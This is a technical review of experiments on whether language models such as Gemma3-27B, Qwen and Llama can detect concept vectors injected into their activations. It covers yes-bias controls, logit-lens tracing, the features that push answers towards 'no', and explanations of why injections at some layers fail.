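A commenter persuaded Morris and Plunkett that detection may not be reliable either, since the model may say yes only as a way to mention the concept. He compared it to a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" into a play, so he writes a brain-stimulation scene in which the patient claims to see one. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post acknowledging this.

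Lindsey addressed this objection with a prompt that lets the model talk about any concept if it detects nothing. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tests the same option in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, along with a prompt that rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates with no false positives, and they also did so when the prompt claimed that only 20% of trials had an injection and told them to be conservative. The mismatch test also counts against the objection, because saying yes to a question about oceans gives the model no obvious opening to mention masquerades.

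Detection was less stable under other wordings. A rigid answer format suppressed it in Gemma but not in Qwen. Describing injections as strong associations, or only asking whether the model noticed anything unusual, produced more false positives and fewer detections in both models. When the researchers removed the chat formatting or gave the detecting role to the "user", Gemma detected fewer injections but still had no false positives. When they turned the test into a story about an AI, Gemma reported injections that hadn't happened.

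These variants address the playwright example well, but not the claim that injection weakens a confident "no". They all ask about injections or unusual experiences, and a weakened "no" would raise the yes rate in every one. The weakening is a form of causal bypassing, because a vector can disturb the answer to a question about injections without being about injections. Morris and Plunkett did not consider this form.

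### Whether one direction produces the yes

Some concept vectors could also raise the yes rate just because they point towards "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by dividing their 500 concepts into 242 that Gemma detected in at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They then took the direction from one group's average vector to the other's. If only this direction mattered, swapping the vectors' components along it between the groups would swap the groups' detection rates, and swapping the rest of each vector would have no effect.

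| Concepts | Original vectors | Component along the direction exchanged | Everything else exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both exchanges moved the rates a little under halfway towards the other group's. The direction matters, but so does the rest of the vector.

They also injected the difference between two concepts, such as bread minus silver, and then the reverse. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes", at most one of the two could trigger it. But both did for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts, and for 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones. They then switched off the 200 components that most strongly promoted "yes", and detection hardly changed.

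This evidence is strong against the idea that injection pushes the model towards "yes" along one line. It is much weaker against the forum study's account, because two opposite vectors can both disturb a confident "no". Macar and colleagues' explanation is close to that account. They find that injection suppresses components that promote a default "no", and many of these components are also active in negative answers to ordinary questions. Their findings and the forum study's account differ on whether a wide range of disturbances would overturn an unrelated "no" as easily as a "no" about injection, and the direction tests don't examine unrelated questions.

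*Did I See It or Think It?* also shows how easily a model can say yes without detecting an injection. The researchers added a direction that makes models report injections more often. With one prompt, reports rose from zero to 80% of injected trials, and in 38.7% the model correctly named the concept as a thought, with only one false alarm on 12 neutral images. With their standard prompt, the same direction raised false alarms to 83%, and the model claimed to have thoughts about "apple" and "happiness".

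### A task without yes or no

Godet's second post, *Introspection via localization* (2025), removes the yes-or-no choice from the test. He shows the model five numbered sentences, injects a vector into one, and starts the model's answer with a claim that the thought is in one of the sentences, so the model only has to supply the number. A general disturbance would lower its accuracy, and a preference for a certain number would leave it at chance (20%), because he injects the same vector into each sentence in turn.

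When Godet injected at layer 18 of 62, Gemma3-27B named the right sentence in 98% of 50 predictions. Among the open models he tested, the ability appeared at around a billion parameters and improved with size. He wrote that the result had changed his mind about introspection in small models, and he now suspects that they can detect injections but are unwilling or unable to say so.

Yes-bias can't explain this success, but the model may still not be recognising an injection. When Godet asked which sentence the model preferred, it picked the injected one only at chance, so the vector doesn't make the model choose that sentence whatever the question. However, a commenter who tested Qwen 2.5 14B found that the model picked the injected sentence at least as accurately when asked about abstractness as when asked about the injection. Godet had made his vectors from pairs such as "dog" and "animal",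 so the vectors may themselves represent abstractness. The model may therefore pick the sentence that seems most abstract or out of place, without representing that someone altered its activations.

The best layer is at 29% of Gemma's depth, far below the 60% where its introspection rate peaks. This shows an early injection can leave the model a usable signal, even at depths where it rarely gives a full report.

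### What would make a peak a peak of detection

A detection curve needs a control curve beside it, from the same vectors, layers and strengths. The control question should have the same length and format as the detection question, and the model should be equally confident of its "no" on both. Here is an invented case in which $d$ starts at −4 on both questions:

| Injection layer | Rise in d, detection question | Rise in d, control question | Difference |
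|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The detection rate peaks at layer 30, where the model says yes 95% of the time, but at that layer it also says yes to the control question 88% of the time. The peak of detection should therefore be read from the last column, which shows the part of the response that is specific to the injection. That part is largest at layer 40, although the detection rate there is only 73%.

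The peak in detection across layers should also appear when the question is inverted, so that the model has to say no to report the injection, and when the wording and length of the prompt change. If the researcher removes the vector before asking the question, the peak can't come from the vector acting directly on the answer.

None of the published peaks meets all these conditions. Qwen's peak at layer 30 has the best support, because first-person detection there is far above the third-person and absurd controls. But those controls aren't matched for the model's starting confidence, and the peak shrinks with a longer prompt. Qwen's late peak at layer 70 fails the third-person control. For Opus 4.1, Lindsey reports that unrelated questions produced no extra yes answers, but Godet objected that Lindsey had not presented the control data. The peak at two-thirds depth shows where correct reports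 were most common, but without control results for each layer, the layer where Opus 4.1 best detects an injection could be different.

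## Following the signal from the injection layer to the answer

To learn how a vector added at layer 37 turns a "no" into a "yes" by layer 62, researchers have to examine the layers in between, because control questions only compare the model's answers. They need to distinguish the layer where they add the concept, the layers where they can detect signs of it, and the layers that determine the answer.

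### Replacement and the logit lens

One way to trace the signal is to replace a single component's output. The researcher runs the same prompt with and without the injection and records what each component adds to the residual stream. They then repeat one run, replacing one component's output with its output from the other run.

Researchers can swap a component's output in either direction. If resetting the component to its uninjected output lowers the detection rate, the model's claims of detection depend partly on how that component responds to the injection. If copying its injected output into a run without injection produces claims of detection, that response is sometimes enough on its own. Finding no effect is weaker evidence, because other components may compensate for the one the researchers reset. An effect also doesn't show what the component computes, since a component that only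 passes the signal along would produce one too.

The other tool is the logit lens. With $W_U$ for the model's output mapping, its reading at a middle layer $\ell$ is:

$$\text{scores}^{\ell} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^{\ell})$$

Norm is the rescaling the model normally applies just before its output. At the last layer, this formula gives the model's actual scores. At a middle layer, it gives the scores the model would produce if all later layers added nothing.

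The lens doesn't intervene on the model, so it can't show that later layers use what it finds. It can also miss information that a middle layer holds in a form the output mapping doesn't convert into the right word, so failing to find a concept is weak evidence that it is absent.

### The MLP at layer 45 in Gemma

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mainly uses replacement. Macar and colleagues injected concepts into Gemma3-27B, mostly at layer 37, and looked for the later components that produce the "yes".

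They found little evidence that attention contributes to detection. For each of 50 promising attention heads, they trained classifiers to predict from the residual stream whether Gemma would detect a concept. Adding the head's output lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average. Resetting whole attention layers, one at a time, also had little effect on detection. This is less surprising if the vector is present at the last token of the prompt, as it is in Lindsey's set-up, because attention then doesn't have to carry it there.

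The MLPs mattered more. The researchers replaced the output of each MLP after the injection layer with its average output in runs without injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Layer 45 was also the only layer whose MLP output from runs with injection significantly raised detection when they copied it into runs without injection.

Layer 45's MLP still mattered most when the injection was moved eight layers, to layer 29. This suggests that this part of the computation has a fixed place in the network, though the evidence comes from only two injection layers. Layer 45 is also only part of the mechanism, since about three-fifths of the detection rate remained after it was reset.

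### Features that favour "No"

An MLP's output mixes many signals, so the next step was to take it apart. Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP with a large number of simpler units called features. Each feature has an activity $a_f$ and adds a fixed direction $g_f$ to the residual stream. The researchers scored how far each one pushes the answer towards "yes":

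$$\text{score}_f = a_f\; g_f \cdot (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})$$

Here $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the vectors that the output mapping uses for "yes" and "no". The 200 features with the most negative scores, which push hardest towards "no", are called gates.

Many gates are most active when there is no injection. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or its reverse. This pattern would fit Lindsey's finding in Opus 4.1 that reversed vectors were about as detectable as normal ones, although nobody has looked for such gates in Claude.

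In the main test, the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to their activity without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gates favour "no" and are strongly active when nothing is injected, so resetting them restored the push towards "no" that the injection had weakened. Switching the gates off should instead produce more "yes" answers.

Here are invented numbers, where $d$ is again the score of "yes" minus the score of "no":

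| Run | Push from the gates | Push from everything else | d | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | −8 | +3 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Injection | −2 | +3 | +1 | 73% |
| Injection, gates reset to uninjected activity | −8 | +3 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Injection, gates set to zero | 0 | +3 | +3 | 95% |

The third row corresponds to the experiment. The fourth is what a reader might imagine on hearing that the researchers "ablated" the gates, since in technical writing "ablate" usually means to remove a component's contribution.

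The opposite swap partly worked. When the researchers took the gates' activity from runs with an injection and copied it into runs without one, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials, although it normally makes no false claims. The same swap with the 200 features that most favour "yes" produced almost no claims. Gemma therefore seems to say "yes" mostly because the injection weakens its tendency to say "no".

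Resetting the gates lowered forced naming by only a fifth, so most of the information Gemma uses to name the concept must reach the answer by another route.

### What weakens the gates

The gates lie mostly in layers 45 to 61, so something must connect them to an injection at layer 37. Macar and colleagues looked for features whose activity rises with injection strength and whose output suppresses the gates. They found hundreds of thousands, most densely in layer 38, and called them evidence carriers. Some have an obvious link to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections or changes of topic in informal text.

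An evidence carrier responds in one direction only, while a gate weakens in both. A small calculation shows how the first can produce the second. Let $x$ be the injection strength along some line, with negative values for the reversed vector. Suppose one carrier responds to positive $x$, another to negative $x$, and each reduces the gate's activity by twice its own:

$$\text{gate} = 10 - 2\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, -x) = 10 - 2|x|$$

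The gate's value is 10 without an injection and 4 when $x$ is 3 or −3. With many pairs of carriers along different lines, a gate could respond to many kinds of injection without distinguishing between them. Gemma could then detect an injection without identifying its content, roughly as Lederman and Mahowald propose for other models.

To test the connection, the researchers reset the carriers of the top gate while a concept was active at strength 4. The gate's activity more than doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six example concepts. They had chosen these carriers for their effect on the gate, so some increase was to be expected, but resetting features with only a weak link to the gate left its activity close to normal. Two other gates behaved the same way.

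The evidence linking the carriers to the answer is weaker. Resetting the top-ranked carriers lowered detection only modestly, perhaps because so many others remained. The top gate's activity is also only weakly correlated with whether Gemma detects a concept (−0.228, or about 5% of the variation). A regression on 4,500 features from the layers after the injection explained 62% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, compared with 44% for the same method using only the concept vectors. So the later layers do more than pass on differences already present in the vectors, but no single gate determines the outcome.

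All the feature experiments concern the last token of the prompt, just before Gemma begins its answer. They therefore cover how the model chooses between "yes" and "no", but nothing later in the answer.

### Gates, refusal and a trained vector

Gemma's training as an assistant seems to have strengthened this circuit. In the base model, the upside-down V is much weaker and no single MLP stands out. This is consistent with the base model's failure to distinguish injected trials from controls.

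The gates and the model's learned habit of refusing odd requests look like two separate obstacles to a "yes". Earlier research had found a direction in activation space that controls refusals, and Macar and colleagues removed it from Gemma. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%. The top gate kept its upside-down V, which suggests that removing refusal leaves the gates in place.

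The researchers trained a vector to improve Gemma's reports and added it at layer 29. It helped even when they injected the concept at later layers. Because layer 29 comes before those injections, the vector can't have carried information about them and must have changed how later layers responded. With the vector in place, the top gate was suppressed and features in later layers contributed more, so a model can reach the same answer with a different mix of components.

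### When attention has to carry the signal

In the sentence task with Llama 3.1 8B, the vector is added to an earlier sentence and the model answers at the last token, so attention has to carry the signal forward. Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 2 into one of five sentences and measured how attention from the last token changed. At layer 3, attention increased most towards the injected sentence in all 32 heads. The change in attention identified the right sentence 67 to 97% of the time in layers 4 to 8, and 37% on average from layer 20 upwards, compared with 20% for guessing.

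The answer emerged more slowly. At layer 4, the logit lens at the last token ranked the right sentence's number highest among the five candidates in 28% of cases. This rose to 60% by layer 12 and levelled off at 72% by layer 20. So attention showed a sign of the injection almost immediately, but the lens did not show a usable answer until about ten layers later.

Over the same layers, the injected direction faded from the residual stream. Hahami and colleagues interpret this as the network recovering from the disturbance. But later layers could also turn the signal into another form, such as a sentence number. The signal measured along the original direction would then decline even if the information remained. The researchers didn't reset any attention heads, so we don't know which changes in attention the answer depends on.

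### A removed vector in Qwen

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues separated the injection from the answer more completely. They added the vector at layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, then removed it before asking the question, so that only a stored trace of it remained.

The logit lens showed the probability of "yes" starting to rise at around layer 48. It peaked at layers 58 to 62, where it approached 100% after an injection when the prompt included the informative document. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, to 39.9% in the model's actual output.

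The study grew out of Theia Vogel's vgel.me post *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, which examined the same model. Vogel saw two separate rises in the probability of "yes". The first, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only with a strong injection and a long prompt. The second began at about layer 52 and lasted until layers 60 to 62. It appeared in every condition, though it was weaker without an injection. Detection therefore has to be judged by the gap between runs with and without an injection, not by a high probability of "yes" at layer 60 alone. Vogel also warns that the logit lens can mislead and treats the two rises as a pattern that still needs an explanation.

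The final answer depended heavily on the prompt. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, give these averages over nine concepts:

| Text added to the prompt | P(yes) without injection | P(yes) with injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Document on how a model might introspect | 0.8% | 39.9% |
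| Poetic text about attention | 46.9% | 30.2% |

The poetic text made the model say "yes" often, but less often when a concept had been injected. So the stored trace of the injection doesn't make "yes" more likely in every context.

The document also doesn't help every model. In Llama 3.3 70B, it raised the rate of "yes" answers in trials without an injection to 97%. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. In Qwen2.5-72B, the document worked well, but so did texts on other subjects.

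Accuracy also depended on the wording of the question. When the 32B model was asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, its accuracy was 68% with no document and 84% with the filler. That question is easier in one respect, because a model could answer it from the concept's activity alone, without detecting the intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown that the model monitors its own states.

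Vogel also tried injecting "cat" at every continuous range of layers, looking for a high probability of "yes", and settled on layers 18 to 33. With the informative document, switching from the old range to this one raised the probability from 53% to 89% for "cat" and from 20% to 73% for "bread", which Vogel hadn't used to choose the range. The new range covers fewer layers, so a larger total injection doesn't explain the gains.

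Oddly, the vectors stopped having their usual effect on what the model said when they were injected in the new range. Asked about its thoughts, the model talked about how it could help the user, whereas with the old range it had talked about cats. A vector's steering strength is therefore a poor guide to how easily a model can report it, and a researcher who chose layers by their steering effect would have missed the better range. The comparison covers two concepts and a handful of sample answers, so it needs repeating.

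### How much of the concept remains

The trace also holds some information about which of the nine concepts was injected. With the standard question, the informative document raised this information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, out of a possible 3.17. For comparison, identifying which of two equally likely groups the concept belonged to would provide 1 bit, and identifying which of three would provide $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits.

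Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got both values by asking the model to choose from a shuffled, numbered list and applying the logit lens at layer 62. This measure also fell in the last layers, so it was lower in the final output.

The highest value in any condition was 1.66 bits, for a poetic question combined with a text on the history of human introspection. An earlier version of the study tested 16 combinations of question and text instead of 24, and its highest value was 1.36 bits. Trying more prompts tends to raise the maximum, so the figures for the standard question better indicate what to expect from a single prompt.

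The average also hides large differences between concepts. These are some of the results at 1.05 bits:

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average, whatever was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model almost always chose "programming" when that was the injected concept, but it also chose it for many other concepts. "Love" is better evidence of specific information, since the model chose it eight times as often after a "love" injection as on average. The model never identified "bread", even though injecting it had clearly raised the probability of "yes" in Vogel's tests. It therefore detected the "bread" injection without identifying the concept, in a design where no active vector could supply the name.

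Across the 24 conditions, prompts that made the model more likely to report an injection also tended to make it better at choosing the injected concept (correlation 0.68). Pearson-Vogel and colleagues take this as a sign that both tasks use a common capacity. The correlations in the two larger models were only 0.23 and 0.19 and not statistically significant, so the relationship may be specific to one model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept Lederman and Mahowald's objection that a trace of the injection can persist without the model recognising it.

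### The drop in the last layers

Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar drop in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and applied the logit lens to trials in which the model coherently denied an injection. In the middle layers after the injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was far higher than in control trials, but it fell again in the late layers.

In the main text, this increase is often 10 to 1,000 times the control level, but in an appendix to the same version it is a million to a trillion times. The ratio equals $e^d$, so $d$ rises by 2.3 to 6.9 in the first range and by 13.8 to 27.6 in the second. The two passages may describe different layers, but the paper doesn't say so.

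The fall at the end is also less informative than the rise in the middle. The analysis included only trials in which the model answered "no", so the ratio had to be low by the last layer, regardless of the earlier layers. The rise is the real finding because the selection did not require it.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoid this selection by averaging over all their trials, and they still see the drop. They suggest three possible causes, none of which they tested. Later training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities. The model may have learned from its original training text that AI assistants don't introspect. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the last layers default to a cautious "no".

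Removing the refusal direction in Gemma greatly increased detection, which supports a role for later training. But this doesn't explain why the drop in Qwen comes so late. Gemma's top gate is at 73% of its depth, while Qwen's "yes" is still near its peak at 91 to 97%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call the Gemma gates a plausible counterpart but say they haven't looked for them in Qwen.

A learned denial also can't easily explain the drop in information about the concept. The researchers left the "no injection" option out of that calculation and rescaled the remaining probabilities, so a general push towards "no injection" would mostly cancel out. Something in the last layers may blur the readings for reasons unrelated to introspection. Applying the lens to an ordinary question about a fact from earlier in the conversation would show whether the same drop occurs there.

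The last layers may correct false signals as well as hide accurate ones, so we can't treat the reading at layer 60 as the model's true detection rate and the final answer as a suppressed version of it. With the informative document, the model's output had a false positive rate of only 0.8%. The rate could be much higher at a middle layer that favours "yes" more.

### Keeping the three depths apart

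For the models where researchers have followed the signal, the depths are:

| Model | Concept added | Sign of it readable | Answer settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B, 62 layers | Layer 37 (60%) | Features respond most densely in layer 38 (61%) | Gates in layers 45–61 (73–98%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 64 layers | Layers 21–42 (33–66%) | "Yes" from about layer 48 (75%), strongest at 58–62 (91–97%) | Still changing in the last layers; no causal test |
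| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | Layer 2 (6%) | Attention at layer 3 (9%), the answer by about layer 12 (38%) | Level from about layer 20 (63%); no causal test |

The last column gives the readout depth, the depth of the layers that turn the injected signal into an answer. Only the Gemma entry comes from interventions. The others come from observing where the logit lens output stops changing, and they could be wrong if the answer depends on something the lens doesn't detect.

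A depth in one column is a poor guide to the depths in the others. In Qwen, the "yes" is clearest at around layer 60, but Vogel's best range for injection was layers 18 to 33. Similarly, the peak at layer 37 in Gemma's injection sweep doesn't mean that detection happens at layer 37, because the sweep varies only where the signal enters. The most important MLP stayed at layer 45 for both injection layers that Macar and colleagues tested.

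Testing more injection layers would show how much that arrangement depends on where the concept is injected. An injection at layer 50 can't affect the MLP at layer 45, so if Gemma still reports it, the report must depend on later components. Repeating the resets at each injection layer would show how much of the detection rate those components can produce without layer 45.

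## Why early and late injections fail

Injections can fail in early layers for a different reason than in late layers. In Opus 4.1, Lindsey saw correct reports in about 20% of trials at the peak, with lower rates in the layers before and after it. None of the usual explanations accounts for both drops.

### The explanations and their premises

Processing depth is an explanation of the lower edge. It rests on four premises:

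- A model builds up a concept over many layers, so "bread" may be little more than a word at layer 5 and have a rich meaning at layer 35.
- The later components that produce a report respond to the developed form.
- A vector recorded at an early layer lacks that form.
- The layers between the injection and the report don't supply it.

The first three have some support. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found few interpretable concepts in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The usual recording method also captures little of the concept in the lowest layers.

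The fourth premise is the weak one. When a model reads the word "bread", it starts with an unprocessed embedding, which later layers develop into a concept. Those layers should be able to do much the same with a vector injected early, if it represents the word accurately. So an early injection should fail only if the vector represents the word poorly, or if the later layers develop the concept but treat it as part of the text. In the second case, the model would have the concept of bread but nothing unusual to report.

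Early injections may also fail because they decay. An early injection passes through more layers than a late one, and each layer may remove part of it.

Readout depth explains why late injections fail. The model has to turn the injected signal into an answer, and a late injection comes too late for that computation. In the fixed-layer version of this explanation, particular layers do the computation, so the signal must enter before them. In the layer-count version, many layers can do it, but a minimum number must remain after the injection.

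The threshold explanation is that the signal arrives in time but the model answers "no" unless the signal is strong. A high threshold lowers the whole curve and doesn't by itself create an edge. But if the signal rises and falls gently with depth, a high threshold can narrow the band, because only injections near the peak are strong enough for the model to report.

### Predictions for a 60-layer model

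Suppose an invented 60-layer model reads out the signal at layer 42. The researcher adds the vector after the injection layer's own computation, so layer 41 is the last place from which it can reach layer 42. Let $q$ be how well a vector expresses the concept in the form that layer 42 responds to, from 0 to 1. Let $r$ be 1 if the injection comes before layer 42 and 0 otherwise. The score of "yes" minus the score of "no" is then

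$$d = -5 + 7\,q\,r$$

Each layer's own vector improves with depth, with $q$ equal to 0.1 at layer 10, 0.3 at layer 20, 0.8 at layer 30 and 1 from layer 36 upwards. A vector from layer 36 has $q = 1$ wherever the researcher adds it, provided that the residual stream carries it up intact. Lowering the threshold by 3 changes the −5 to −2. These are the resulting detection rates:

| Injection layer | Each layer's own vector | Layer-36 vector everywhere | Own vector, lower threshold |
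|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 88% | 21% |
| 20 | 5% | 88% | 52% |
| 30 | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| 40 | 88% | 88% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 12% |
| No injection | 0.7% | 0.7% | 12% |

With each layer's own vector, the model reports injected concepts only within a band of layers much like Claude's. Using the layer-36 vector instead removes the band's lower edge but doesn't move its upper edge. If a researcher saw this in a real model, poor early vectors would be the best explanation for the early failures.

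If early injections still failed with the layer-36 vector, the quality of the vector couldn't be the cause. The researcher could then test for decay by measuring how much of the vector remains by layer 41. If decay is the cause, little should remain. If most of it remains, the model might be treating the concept as text, and it should mention the concept when asked what it has just read.

A lower threshold helps only where some signal arrives. At layer 20, it raises detection from 5% to 52%. At layer 50, it raises detection to 12%, but the false positive rate also rises to 12%, so the model still doesn't distinguish injections from control trials.

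None of these curves can distinguish the two versions of readout depth, because layer 41 would be the last successful injection layer whether the injection must come before layer 42 or must leave 19 layers remaining. A researcher could test this by resetting individual layers, as Macar and colleagues did in Gemma, for each of several injection layers. Resetting layer 42 will always matter most if the fixed-layer version is right, while the important layers will move with the injection if the layer-count version is right.

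Testing models of different depth would also help distinguish these explanations. If a model needs 19 more layers after the injection, the last successful injection in a 30-layer model would be at layer 11, or 37% of the depth. If the readout layer is instead at the same relative depth as before (70%), the last successful injection would be at layer 20.

Nobody has yet plotted the layer-36 curve for a real model, so the evidence on the lower edge is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite.

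### Llama 3.1 8B succeeds only in its first layers

In Llama 3.1 8B, Hahami and colleagues found almost the reverse of the band in Claude. They number the model's 32 layers from 0. Five of their ten concepts were concrete nouns such as "trumpets", and five were more abstract. They made the vectors for the abstract concepts from contrasting sentences. For "betrayal", one friend reveals a secret and another keeps it. They always injected the vectors on the tokens of a sentence, not on the question or the answer.

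Their first task was a yes-or-no question about whether Llama had detected an injected thought at a certain sentence. They tested injections at eight layers and five strengths, and measured $d$ at the start of the answer. At layer 0 and strength 5, accuracy was 97.3% after they adjusted for Llama's usual preference for "no".

Even with the injection, Llama leaned towards "no" on average, so this doesn't mean that it said yes 97% of the time. The injection raised $d$ from −3.96 to an average of −0.77.

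They then injected the same vectors while asking factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At layer 0 and strength 5, $d$ rose by 3.22, slightly more than on the detection question. The match held at every depth. These are the average changes in $d$ over all five strengths:

| Injection layer | Detection question | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
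| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two changes differed by only 0.01 on average. Hahami and colleagues conclude that a general shift in the answers fully explains Llama's apparent detection. The early peak in the curve is where the injection most disturbs yes-or-no answers of any kind.

A general shift towards "yes" can't help with their other two tasks. In one, they injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths so that a preference for "1" or "2" would cancel out. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. When they injected at layer 3, Llama was right 83% of the time for strengths 3 and 7, and 73% for strengths 2 and 6. Across layers 15 to 30, its accuracy averaged 47%.

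The other was the task of finding the injected sentence. The researchers started Llama's answer with a claim of detection, so the model only had to supply the sentence's number. Accuracy fell from its peak of 88% at layer 2 to 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4, each at the best strength they report for that layer. From layer 11 to layer 20, accuracy was no better than guessing.

Llama succeeds with injections at layers 0 to 5, does worse at later layers, and clearly fails from about layer 15. Hahami and colleagues explain this by three processes. Attention heads route information about the disturbance to the last token. Later layers integrate it into an answer, mostly between layers 4 and 20. At the same time, the signal decays as the residual stream returns towards its normal course. On this account, a late injection leaves too few layers for integration, and decay weakens the signal before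 it can affect the answer.

The routing part of this account is plausible, but the rest doesn't fit the layer counts well. Hahami and colleagues estimate that integration takes 10 to 15 layers. An injection at layer 11 leaves 20 layers, and Llama still fails. A shortage of layers might explain the failure at layer 20, but not the one at layer 11.

Decay alone has the opposite problem of favouring late injection, because a signal from layer 2 has to last through 29 more layers and one from layer 20 only 11. Decay could matter only if integration is slow and late signals fade before it finishes, but that again leaves layer 11 unexplained.

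The explanation fits better if the routing happens at fixed layers. If particular heads in layers 3 to 8 do it, an injection at layer 11 comes too late for them, however many layers remain. Hahami and colleagues call layers 3 to 8 the critical window, but they traced attention only after an injection at layer 2, so the window might just be the layers above wherever the injection happens. Tracing attention after an injection at layer 11 would show whether the window moves with the injection.

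### Why this task favours early layers

Injection strength is the first likely explanation, since a vector of length 1 has less effect as the residual stream grows across layers. The best reported strengths rise from 5 at layers 2 and 3 to 8 at layer 4, as expected if later injections need to be stronger.

Rubin and colleagues largely removed this problem in their version of the sentence task by scaling each vector to four times the typical length of the stream at the injection layer. OLMo 3 32B still did far worse with injection at layer 6 than at layer 0, so unequal relative strength can't be the whole explanation, at least in OLMo. Rubin and colleagues caution that injections of equal relative size may still damage the computation unequally.

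At the bottom of the network, injecting a vector four times as long as the residual stream comes close to changing the text itself. If the vector is at right angles to the stream, their sum is $\sqrt{1 + 4^2} \approx 4.1$ times as long as the original stream. After the model rescales this sum, the original content of each token is only about 24% of its normal size. The later layers then process a sentence in which the injected vector has mostly replaced the words. The model can find this sentence much as it would find a sentence of nonsense in a list.

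This also explains why the early vector doesn't need to represent anything well. Half of Rubin and colleagues' trials used random directions. Hahami and colleagues attribute Llama's success to general-purpose mechanisms that also process ordinary text, rather than to special circuits for introspection.

In the sentence task, the model therefore has to work out where something odd happened, while in Lindsey's task it has to work out whether something happened and what it was. This difference seems to matter more than which model is used or which tokens receive the injection. Gemma3-27B also did well with an early injection in Godet's sentence task, and Opus 4.1 kept its usual best layer when Lindsey injected the vector only on a sentence but asked for the concept.

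Processing depth would predict this pattern, because an undeveloped vector is enough to mark a place in the text, but naming a concept takes a vector that represents it. Consistent with this, Lederman and Mahowald found that detection in Qwen3-235B peaked with early injection and naming peaked with late injection. But late vectors also affect the output directly, which would make naming peak late even if early vectors represented their concepts well.

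### A detector trained at four depths

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to report injections, which makes it possible to test whether early injections fail because models haven't learned to report them. They fine-tuned seven open models by adding small sets of trainable weights throughout each network. During training, they injected 500 concepts at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Half of the training examples contained an injected concept that the model had to name. In others, they injected nothing or random noise, and the correct answer was that there was no injected thought.

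On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training. It named 71.2% of the concepts and made no false claims.

They then varied the injection depth. The main table in the paper trains and tests a model at each depth. An appendix gives a second set of results for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers:

| Test | 25% depth | 50% | 67% | 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
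| Gemma 2 9B, trained at each depth | 44%, with 100% false positives | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B, appendix | 12% | 88% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at each depth | 35% | 35% | 88% | 77% |

A detector trained on injections at layer 28 might fail at layer 11 partly because it wasn't trained on vectors from that layer, but this can't be the full explanation, since training at 25% depth didn't produce a working detector (first row). The appendix's 12% result may well come from a detector trained at layer 28, since the appendix calls 67% the default depth and doesn't mention retraining. If so, the same detector also worked at 50% and 83%, so changing the layer doesn't always make it fail.

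Fonseca Rivera and Africa say that early layers fail because "semantic representations are not yet formed". Their training makes this explanation more plausible, because the model had to name concepts and ignore noise, and it could not have done this with a vector that marked a place without representing anything. This may be why injections in early layers fail here but succeed in the sentence task.

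The evidence is weaker than it looks, however. At 25% depth, Gemma claimed an injection in every trial without one, but in only 44% of trials with one. If no signal had reached the answer, the two rates would have been equal. Instead, the injection stopped Gemma from claiming one in more than half of trials. Some of those answers may have been garbled, but a failed training run seems a likelier explanation than a signal that never reached the answer.

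Weak vectors could also have caused the early failures. The paper includes a simple theory of how detectable an injection is:

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the residual stream varies in each direction from one prompt to another. Suppose a vector of length 10 is injected at strength 1. If the stream normally varies by 5 along the vector's direction, the ratio is 2. If it varies by 20, the ratio is 0.5, and the injection is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Detection in Gemma rose from almost nothing at strength 0.5 to 94% at strength 2, so a moderate loss of signal can make detection fail.

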